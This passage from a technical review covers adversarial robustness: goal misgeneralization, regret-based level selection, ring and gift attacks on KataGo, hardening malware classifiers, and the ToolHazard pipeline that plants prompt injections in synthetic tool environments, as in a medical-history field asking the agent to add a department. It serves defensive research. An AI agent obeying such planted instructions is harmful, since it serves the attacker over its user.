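Both rules are correct in every inbox the generator can make, so a test on new inboxes from the same generator would not show which one the agent learned. The agent might learn rule A, which requires recognizing an attack, but rule B is simpler because it only requires checking an address. Varying the user's task makes the inboxes look more diverse but does not help.

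Suppose one coin toss determines the sender and another determines whether the inbox contains hidden instructions. The rules then disagree in about half of all inboxes, and the chance that they agree in all of ten inboxes is less than one in a thousand. If the generator varies twenty properties in this way, with two values each, there are over a million combinations, but any two properties still differ in about half of the inboxes. A developer therefore doesn't need to generate every combination to rule out simple shortcuts like rule B, though ruling out shortcuts that depend on several properties at once would take more inboxes.

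It is harder to think of the right properties to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never separated color from shape, so its training scores could not have shown which of the two it was following.

### When the separating levels are rare

A generator may also separate two properties only occasionally. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when that is too seldom. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a shortcut fails only in a share α of training levels. An agent that always takes the shortcut loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.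 If

α ≤ ε

the shortcut is good enough to survive training. CoinRun agents with unlimited levels, for instance, finished about 2 points short of solving everything. A shortcut that failed in 1% of levels could in principle account for part of that shortfall without anyone noticing. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

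Abdel Sadek and colleagues used domain randomization to train a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in one where the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The program kept generating new mazes throughout training, so even below the threshold the mouse must have seen many with the cheese elsewhere, but they were too small a share of its training to change what it learned.

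### Choosing levels by the agent's failures

Developers can give rare levels more weight by training the agent on the levels it handles badly. In an early version, *Illuminating Generalization* raised the difficulty of the levels as the agent improved. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead returns the agent to levels where its reward predictions were most wrong, on the theory that it has the most to learn there. Combined with the best earlier method, this approach raised scores on new Procgen levels by more than 76% over standard training.

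Large forecasting errors don't guarantee that a level is useful. Later methods mostly follow Dennis and colleagues in using regret, here the shortfall from the best score achievable in a level. The version of level replay that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of new levels and let the agent play them without learning from them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level, and keep those with the highest regret in a store of fixed size.
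3. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their estimates as it improves.
4. Alternate between new and stored levels.

A mouse that always runs to the corner falls far short of the best possible score when the cheese is elsewhere. This gap is called regret, and regret-based methods fill their store of training levels with mazes where it is high. When the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of generated mazes, every regret-based method tested taught the mouse to find it, but domain randomization did not. The strongest method also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from a substitute like running to the corner.

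Few real tasks have a program that calculates the best possible score. Without one, the method has to estimate regret from the best score the agent has ever achieved in a level, and that estimate is too low if the agent has never done well there. In the game with keys and chests, this error made the level-editing method perform worse than plain domain randomization. The methods can also only select levels that the generator or the edits produce. When the generator always put the cheese in the corner, the methods failed unless the edits could move it.

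Another difficulty is that some regret may be impossible to remove, for example because the agent can't see enough of the level to play it perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can get stuck on such levels, even though the agent could still improve on others. The paper proposes a modified method that lets the agent keep learning.

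In a game against an opponent, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. An open arena may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, and a winding one against an opponent who hides. The doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives an example with four levels and three opponents. Separately choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4. The best pair has a regret of 0.6, though neither its level nor its opponent has the highest average. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, therefore chooses the level and opponent together. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, agents trained with MAESTRO did better against unfamiliar opponents on levels designed by people than agents whose levels and opponents had been chosen separately. This is a reason to expect that security training would also benefit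 from choosing the environment and the attack together, though the experiment did not involve language models.

### Choosing tasks for language-model agents

Researchers now use similar methods to train agents that work at a computer's command line. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 existing tasks and measures how often the agent solves each one. A program then selects whether a language model should make each task harder, easier, or different but about as difficult. The goal is to produce tasks that the agent solves half the time. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails.

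The program scores each option by

F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.08)

where p is the predicted success rate after the change. It assumes that a full step in difficulty shifts the rate by 25 points. For a task the agent solves 75% of the time, making it harder gives p = 0.5 and the top score of 1. Keeping the difficulty the same scores 0.46, and making the task easier scores 0.04. The language model then rewrites the instructions, files, tests and reference solution together, and the task enters training only if the reference solution passes the tests.

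After training on 100 such tasks, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters improved from 40.0% to 49.2% on one benchmark of command-line tasks and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. Both benchmarks measure competence rather than security. The best fixed recipe for rewriting tasks, which ignored the agent's success rate, reached 46.8% and 27.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on generated tasks. Matching their difficulty to the agent added just over 2 points on each benchmark.

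Increasing difficulty alone may not be enough. An agent that relies on a shortcut that always works in training has a high success rate, so the program will request harder tasks. Those tasks could be harder only because they have larger files or stricter output formats, and the shortcut would still work. The equivalent in CoinRun would be adding more saws and chasms but keeping the coin in the same place in every level.

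## Go programs trained against successive attackers

Unlike the robot hands and the CoinRun agents, Go programs have faced opponents trained specifically to beat them. The main target has been KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments, which learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches by trying out promising moves and replies and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower.

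### Why Go favors the defender

Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) because it should be easy to defend. KataGo's ordinary play is far above human level. They estimate that its networks from December 2023 and May 2024 need only 64 visits to surpass the highest human rating on record. An attacker can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, while someone attacking an email agent can write any text. One player's gain is also the other's loss, so resisting attacks and playing well are in principle the same goal, and a Go program gains nothing from refusing to play.

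KataGo also faced an opponent in every training game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that idealized self-play provably ends in a strategy no opponent can exploit.

The experiments gave the attackers an advantage by letting them run a copy of KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked and by keeping that copy fixed while they trained against it. They couldn't read the network's internal weights, however.

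### The cyclic attack

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. A player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker starts a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it with fewer and fewer adjacent empty points. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group in the middle, as an amateur would. But its network evaluates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

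Wang and colleagues found this attack by training a small network in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones. The network learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker they trained learned a different trick, getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team then blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and trained another attacker, which found the ring.

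The attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Yet it loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well. It also beat other leading Go programs that it had not trained against, and human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

### Three defenses

The most direct defense was to train KataGo on the attack. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, began starting some of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits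 of search per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much of this training. A new ring attacker, trained with 13% as much compute as KataGo, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, trained with 6% as much, won 91% at 512 visits without using a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing, and an attacking group that had looked lost survives.

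Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's fell to 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which built a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

Their second defense alternated attack and defense automatically, as some developers now do for language-model agents. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Even so, it became a somewhat weaker player. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network beat the final defender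 in 66% of games, though both were far above human level.

The third defense used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. In a vision transformer, any part of the board can influence any other within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and at a similar strength it won two of three games against professionals.

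The table gives the results for all three defenses. The attackers always searched with 600 visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Earlier ring attacker | 4,096 | 3% | – |
| | New | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
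| | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | From round eight | 300 | about 3% | – |
| | From round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New, from an early attacker that did not use rings | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | New, from the original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | Same | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% | – |
| | New | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

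The original attacker's 2.5% win rate does not show that the transformer learned a defense, because the transformer had no training against attacks. The attacker plays Go poorly and had trained only against convolutional networks, so even its few wins are surprising.

### Variants that people barely notice

Every successful attacker in the table except the gift attack relied on a ring. The rings differed in size and position, and most of all in the group inside them. One attacker built a very large inner group, others kept it small, and the ninth made a tiny diamond. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, by capturing the inner group in time. By contrast, each KataGo defender in the nine rounds could beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually even the early ones, but often lost to the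 next variant.

A test on a small board shows how closely the mistake depends on the ring. Tseng and colleagues set up an 11-by-11 position with a ring, in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they broke the ring by swapping a single stone, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Distance is a poor explanation for the error on such a small board. The result counts against Wu's suggestion about convolutional networks, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

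The attacks also transferred to new defenders better than the defenses did to new attacks. The attacker from round nine had not trained against the December 2023 network, but it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. One of the researchers, an expert player, imitated the big oblong ring by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Poor generalization or too little variety

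Tseng and colleagues give two explanations for these failures. One is that defenses generalize poorly, since the network needs many examples of each variant, while a person needs only a few examples from the whole family. Wu gives a similar account in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He thinks the network relies on rules of thumb about which groups are safe, which work for ordinary groups but fail for rings because rings are rare in its training games. Hand-made examples correct most of the errors. But a ring's safety also depends on how many empty points each group has, which of those points the groups share, and where nearby groups are, and there are too many combinations for anyone to cover them all.

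The other possible explanation is too little diversity in training. In self-play, KataGo's only opponent has the same blind spots, so it is unlikely to attack a ring that KataGo wrongly rates as safe. The nine rounds added opponents, but each new opponent started as a copy of the previous one. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or training a population of players with different strategies.

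These diagnoses are connected, because the amount of variety a defender needs depends on how much it learns from each example. The nine rounds offer a little evidence on whether more variety would be enough. Tseng and colleagues tested the successive defenders against an attacker that none of them had met, the ring attacker trained on the December 2023 network. The defenders improved steadily through round four, so training on some rings had helped against an unfamiliar one, but the next five rounds brought no further gain. That may be because the later attackers were too similar, or because several of them were weak. A broader set of attacks might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

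### Attack cost as a measure of security

No Go program is unbeatable, so Tseng and colleagues also define security by what an attack costs. In a simplified form, the security of a defender π is

R(π) = min C(a) / C(π)

where C is the compute used in training, and the minimum is over all attackers a that beat π in at least half of their games. A defender is secure in this sense if nobody can beat it cheaply. Researchers can only find an upper limit for R, because a cheaper attack may exist that they have missed. The limit can't usefully exceed 100%, since anyone who spends as much as the defender did could train an equal player and win half the games.

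The percentages in the table are hard to compare because they include training that an attacker inherited from earlier attackers. The figure for the transformer's attacker is 467% because it includes 2,223 GPU-days of training inherited from the original attacker (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here a V100). Its further training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days beyond what it inherited, which is 0.7% of KataGo's total. The compute needed for an attack therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can build on each other's work, and in practice they often can.

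The attacker's share also depends on how long the defender trained on ordinary Go. The original attacker used 2,223 GPU-days, and the one that beat the May 2024 network used 3,671, including inherited training. That is 65% more, but the share fell from 10% to 9% because KataGo's own training had nearly doubled.

The comparison is very different if it includes only the compute added over the nine rounds. The defenders' extra training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. But a developer who wants to prepare for new attacks has to find them first, and so needs compute for both.

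### What the training achieved

The project's own summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The defenses helped most when the defender searched more. Two attackers trained separately against the defender from the last of the nine rounds won most games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and they improved little with further training. Against the undefended network, the original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits.

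When the defender used less search, however, the training may not have increased the compute needed to beat it. After about 500 GPU-days, one of those two attackers was winning over 60% of games against a defender using 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer than that to learn to beat the undefended network. Even if an attacker stalls, the defender may not be safe. The original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked. The attacker from round nine trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536.

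An attacker that wins 4% of its games has about a 98% chance of winning at least once in 100 independent games, so holding it to that rate gives little protection if it needs only one win and can keep playing.

### Later work on KataGo

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done better against the original ring attacker. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained the network on a million human games, then had it play the attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker won 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. This suggests that architecture affects how often a program loses to a ring attack, even if changing it doesn't remove the weakness. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their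 network, and every defense in the table also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. According to the update log of KataGo's public training run, the first official release to support the transformer architecture came in July 2026, and the run began switching to transformers in August. The log describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but includes no results against cyclic attacks. Since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a new ring attacker at 65,536 visits, the switch alone is not a good reason to think the weakness has gone.

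## Malware, botnet and text classifiers hardened with unrealistic attacks

Every attack on KataGo consisted of legal moves, so anything that beat it in training could also beat it in a real game. In other areas of security, developers can train systems on attacks that could never occur in reality, which are often much easier to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training also protects classifiers against attacks that could occur. Classifiers are programs that sort inputs into categories such as "malicious" and "harmless".

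### Changing the numbers and changing the file

A malware classifier usually works on a list of numbers, called features, that software extracts from a file. The features might record which functions the program imports and how often each byte value occurs. A feature-space attack changes the numbers until the classifier gives the wrong answer. A problem-space attack edits the file itself, and the software then extracts new features from it.

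If z is the file and φ(z) is its list of features, a feature-space attack looks for a list x̂ close to φ(z) that the classifier labels harmless. A problem-space attack looks for a series of edits T such that the edited file T(z) still works and the classifier labels φ(T(z)) harmless. Because φ can't generally be reversed, there may be no working file with the features x̂.

Suppose the features of some network traffic include the number of connections, the average bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections averaging 500 bytes must total 5,000. If an attack raises the total to 6,000 without changing the other two numbers, no real traffic could have the resulting features. Some feature-space attacks follow such rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues count them as realistic only if the rules guarantee that a real object could have the features they produce.

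### The three tests

The first classifiers sorted short texts (film reviews, tweets and news items). The second group looked for traffic from three botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the last classifier looked for Windows malware.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Small language model | Neural network | Random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) |
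| Unrealistic attack | DeepWordBug changes letters: "pKorly executed comedy" | PGD shifts the features in whatever direction most misleads the classifier | PGD; MoEvA2, which evolves feature changes, with or without rules |
| Realistic attack | TextFooler and PWWS substitute synonyms: "faintly executed comedy" | FENCE changes related features together | AIMED edits the file and runs it to check that it still works |
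| Seconds per unrealistic example | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.002 (PGD), 36 (MoEvA2) |
| Seconds per realistic example | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.95 | 45.3 |

Realistic examples took about 4 to 22,650 times as long to generate as the fastest unrealistic ones. Someone also has to design edits that keep a program working and test them in isolation so that the malware doesn't infect the laboratory's computers.

Within each test, Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same number of training examples from every attack. They trained the text models for one pass on ordinary sentences and four on attacked ones, the botnet detectors for ten passes, and the malware detector on altered versions of the same 1,500 malicious files. They then measured the share of realistic attacks that each classifier still labeled correctly.

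| Data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
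| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4% to 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples fully protected the botnet detectors, helped the text classifiers a little and did nothing useful for the malware detector. Neris is the most convincing botnet result because that detector had failed every time without hardening. The Rbot detector was poor even without an attack. It scored 63.5 at telling botnet traffic from normal traffic, where guessing scores 50.

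In the malware test, all the MoEvA2 examples satisfied the constraints the team had written down, which covered some of the domain's rules. They took almost as long to generate as AIMED's but protected the detector no better than the other unrealistic examples. In the text test, training on realistic examples also helped against a second realistic attack. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy on offensive tweets under PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0%, compared with 28.0% for training on DeepWordBug.

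Using more unrealistic examples did not change the result. Even with four times as many, the text models did not match those hardened with realistic attacks, and the malware detector's accuracy stayed flat as the number rose from 1,500 to 6,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they won't help at any scale. A fourfold increase is weak evidence for that, because PGD can produce over 22,000 examples in the time AIMED takes to produce one.

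### Direction and distance

To explain the split, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move an input. They measured direction with cosine similarity. If the unrealistic attack changes the features by u and the realistic one changes them by r, then

cos(u, r) = (u · r) / (|u| |r|)

The result is 1 if both changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

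Suppose there are only two features, and the realistic attack adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second, so r = (3, 4), a move of 5 units. An unrealistic attack that makes the change (4, 3) scores

(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Training on it would probably help, because it teaches the classifier to distrust inputs that have shifted in roughly the direction of the real attack. An attack that makes the change (4, −1) scores

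(4 × 3 − 1 × 4) / (4.12 × 5) = 0.39

It moves the second feature the wrong way, so the classifier learns little about what happens when that feature rises.

Cosine similarity ignores distance. The change (0.8, 0.6) also scores 0.96 but covers only 1 unit, and a classifier could learn to resist it and still fail 5 units out. The second measure, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call aggressiveness, covers this:

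aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

Here D is the distance between two inputs, x is the original input, x̂ is the attacked version, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest ordinary example that the classifier correctly places in the attacker's target category. If the nearest harmless file is 10 units away, the realistic attack has an aggressiveness of 0.5 and the small change has an aggressiveness of 0.1. Dividing by this distance makes scores from different domains easier to compare.

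The last column of the next table shows the improvement from unrealistic hardening as a share of the improvement from realistic hardening, calculated from the accuracies above.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
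| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

### How far three domains support the explanation

The malware row fits the explanation, but the text and botnet rows are in the opposite order to the one it predicts. The text attacks matched closely in both direction and distance, yet unrealistic training brought less than a third of the improvement. For the Neris and Virut botnets, a match in distance was apparently unnecessary, because unrealistic training still protected the classifiers completely when the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as PGD did.

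Dyrmishi and colleagues give another reason in each case. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so DeepWordBug's letter changes left some regions uncovered. In the botnet test, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Both reasons are plausible, but the team found them after seeing the results. Spread is also an inconsistent predictor, since the difference was only 6% for non-offensive tweets.

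The domains also differed in other ways, including classifier type and training method. The malware detector was the only random forest. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't provide, so the team ran PGD on a separate neural network and trained the forest on the resulting examples. This may explain some of PGD's failure, but probably not all of it, since MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and also failed.

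The cosine of 0.39 between the malware attacks means they had a good deal in common, since two random directions across the detector's 24,222 features would almost always score within 0.02 of zero. AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26 may not be typical of its files. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. These two entries are probably swapped, because distances can't be negative and a few thousand files with so low an average can't vary that much. If so, a small number of extreme files dominate AIMED's average.

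The six rows are best treated as three observations, because datasets in the same domain share their attacks and classifier design. They make it plausible that badly mismatched examples don't help, but they can't show how close the match has to be. Using the measures to make forecasts also requires some realistic examples for comparison.

### Mismatched attacks in other malware studies

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained Android malware detectors on changes to their input features and found that this gave little or no protection against edited apps. The gap between these detectors and ones retrained on edited apps reached 96%.

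Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows malware detector that converts each file into an image. The PGD attack slightly alters every pixel, whereas the MalGuise attack reroutes function calls in the program, which changes only small parts of the image. Without hardening, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded against 12.9% of files, with up to 240 search steps per file. One form of training on PGD cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% but left MalGuise's at 13.8%. PGD training had little room to help here, because MalGuise was weak against this detector from the start. Training on MalGuise cut MalGuise's rate to 5.1% but clearly failed to protect against PGD, which still succeeded every time.

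Even training on the right attack may not make a detector secure. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), the paper that introduced MalGuise, reports that the attack still got past three other detectors 51%, 55% and 83% of the time after its researchers retrained them on MalGuise's own examples. MalGuise could search again for edits that worked against the retrained detector.

### When unrealistic training works better

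In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues found that training on realistic attacks is not always better. They hardened Android malware detectors with unrealistic attacks and with two realistic ones, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. They report that a neural network with a large, sparse set of features, when trained on PK-Greedy, reached 63.6% accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA, an unrealistic attack, it reached 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

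With a smaller, denser set of features, the order reversed. Training on EvadeDroid gave about 85% against both realistic attacks, while training on JSMA gave 51% and 65%. Bostani and colleagues attribute successful transfer to overlap between the features changed in training and those changed in the attack. This agrees with the botnet result, where both attacks relied on the same feature, and could explain why matching the overall direction is not enough.

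They also found that neural networks often became more robust when unrealistic examples made up a larger share of their training, contrary to the prediction that a larger share would never help. Simpler classifiers lost more performance on ordinary files. PGD training lowered a linear classifier's F1 score on these files, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%.

Combining realistic and unrealistic attacks also worked best in a related case involving language models. *MixAT* (2025) describes training models to refuse harmful requests. One method that takes little compute alters embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the model, and the altered values generally match no real text. After training on these alone, the model Zephyr-7B still gave a harmful answer to at least one of several attacks for 70% of requests. Training only on real paraphrased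 attacks left the figure at 77.5%. Training on paraphrased attacks with altered embeddings lowered it to 15%, perhaps because the alterations then started from text an attacker could write.

### Realistic attacks with too little variety

Realistic training has become faster since 2022. Bostani and colleagues recorded in advance how each valid edit changes an app's features, so they could search through combinations of edits without rebuilding the app. This cut the time per example from over 200 seconds to about one second, though one pass of training could still take 15 hours.

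In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to compare two realistic attacks on Android malware detectors. Both attacks add pieces of code from harmless apps to malware, using the same collection of pieces. One attack, APG, always picks the piece that helps most at each step. The other, REPLICANT, learns by trial and error and produces many different combinations as it learns. The team hardened seven detectors for 15 rounds, then gave the attackers full access and unlimited queries.

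Detectors hardened on APG still failed against 35.6% of APG's attacks and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. Those hardened on REPLICANT failed against 16.3% of APG's attacks and 9.9% of REPLICANT's. Since both attacks were realistic and used the same pieces of code, the difference probably comes from the variety of combinations in training. The improvement came with a drop in the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month, from 80.4% to 74.8%.

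McFadden and colleagues then repeated the hardening with only half of the code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use the full collection. Varied combinations had protected the detectors against new arrangements of familiar pieces, but gave little protection when the attacker had new ones.

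## ToolHazard: synthesized tool environments tested on a hand-built benchmark

Like those malware detectors, an AI agent has to cope with things missing from its training, because each customer has different tools and records. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write dozens of small software systems and plant prompt injections in them. They trained two models to finish users' tasks despite the injections, then tested both on new systems from the same pipeline and on the AgentDojo benchmark, which other researchers had built largely by hand. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether security learned in generated environments carries over to others.

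### How the pipeline builds and attacks an environment

1. A language model reads an example task from a public collection and infers what kind of software it belongs to, such as a hospital billing system. It lists the system's records, rules and operations, then writes them as a Python program whose functions become the agent's tools.
2. One model calls the tools with valid and invalid inputs. Another reads the source code and the changed records to judge whether each tool worked. The pipeline drops environments that fail too often.
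3. A model fills the system with invented records and writes a user task that involves looking something up and then changing something.
4. A model searches for fields that hold free text, that one tool can write to and that another tool shows to the agent. The pipeline then watches an agent do the task without any attack and keeps only the fields it reads.
5. A model invents an unrelated task for the attacker, wraps it in one of six styles of prompt injection and adds it to the end of the field's text.
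6. When the agent has finished, code checks the final records to see how much of the user's task and how much of the attacker's task it completed.

In one example, a patient's medical history field contains a planted request for the agent to add a new department to the hospital's system.

The pipeline produced 191 working environments, which Mou and colleagues split into 140 for training and 51 for testing. Only 60 of the training environments and 28 of the test environments had a suitable text field that the agent read during its task. The 191 environments are apparently the same ones that *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used to teach agents ordinary tool use, since the number, the split and the sources of the example tasks all match.

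More than half of the 28 test environments concern health, compared with about a tenth of the training environments, so the test covers somewhat different subjects. Mou and colleagues describe the two sets as disjoint, but the name of an online shop's product review system appears in both lists. Three graduate students reviewed the test environments and 92 candidate tasks, of which 87 remained. The code's verdicts matched the students' in more than 95% of sampled runs.

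### The training and its reward

For each of the 60 training environments, the team generated five sets of records, each with one task, and combined every task with all six styles of attack. This gave 1,800 attacks. The team then removed those that were faulty or that the agent would never have come across, which left 1,040.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used 711 of the 1,040 samples, the models imitated successful runs in environments without attacks. The other 329 samples were for reinforcement learning (RL), this time with the attacks in place. The reward for a run τ was

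R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

where R_task measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and R_injected how much of the attacker's.

| What the agent does | R_task | R_injected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes only the user's task | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completes both tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Completes only the attacker's task | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that refuses to work therefore earns no more reward than one that follows every instruction it reads. To earn the full reward, an agent has to ignore the injection and continue with its task.

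The second stage of training ran for at most 50 steps. Each step used 64 tasks from the 329 samples and compared eight attempts at each task, which amounts to about ten passes through the samples at most. All the models' direct practice in resisting attacks came from these samples, a small set compared with the thousands of levels that game agents needed.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four environments for *AgentDojo* and wrote the user tasks by hand. They filled the environments with invented data, some of it written by language models, and inspected all the model-written data. Each environment has its own attacker goals, and every user task is paired with every attacker goal in its environment. In the banking environment, for example, the user might want a bill paid while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

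| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases in 2024 | Test cases in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

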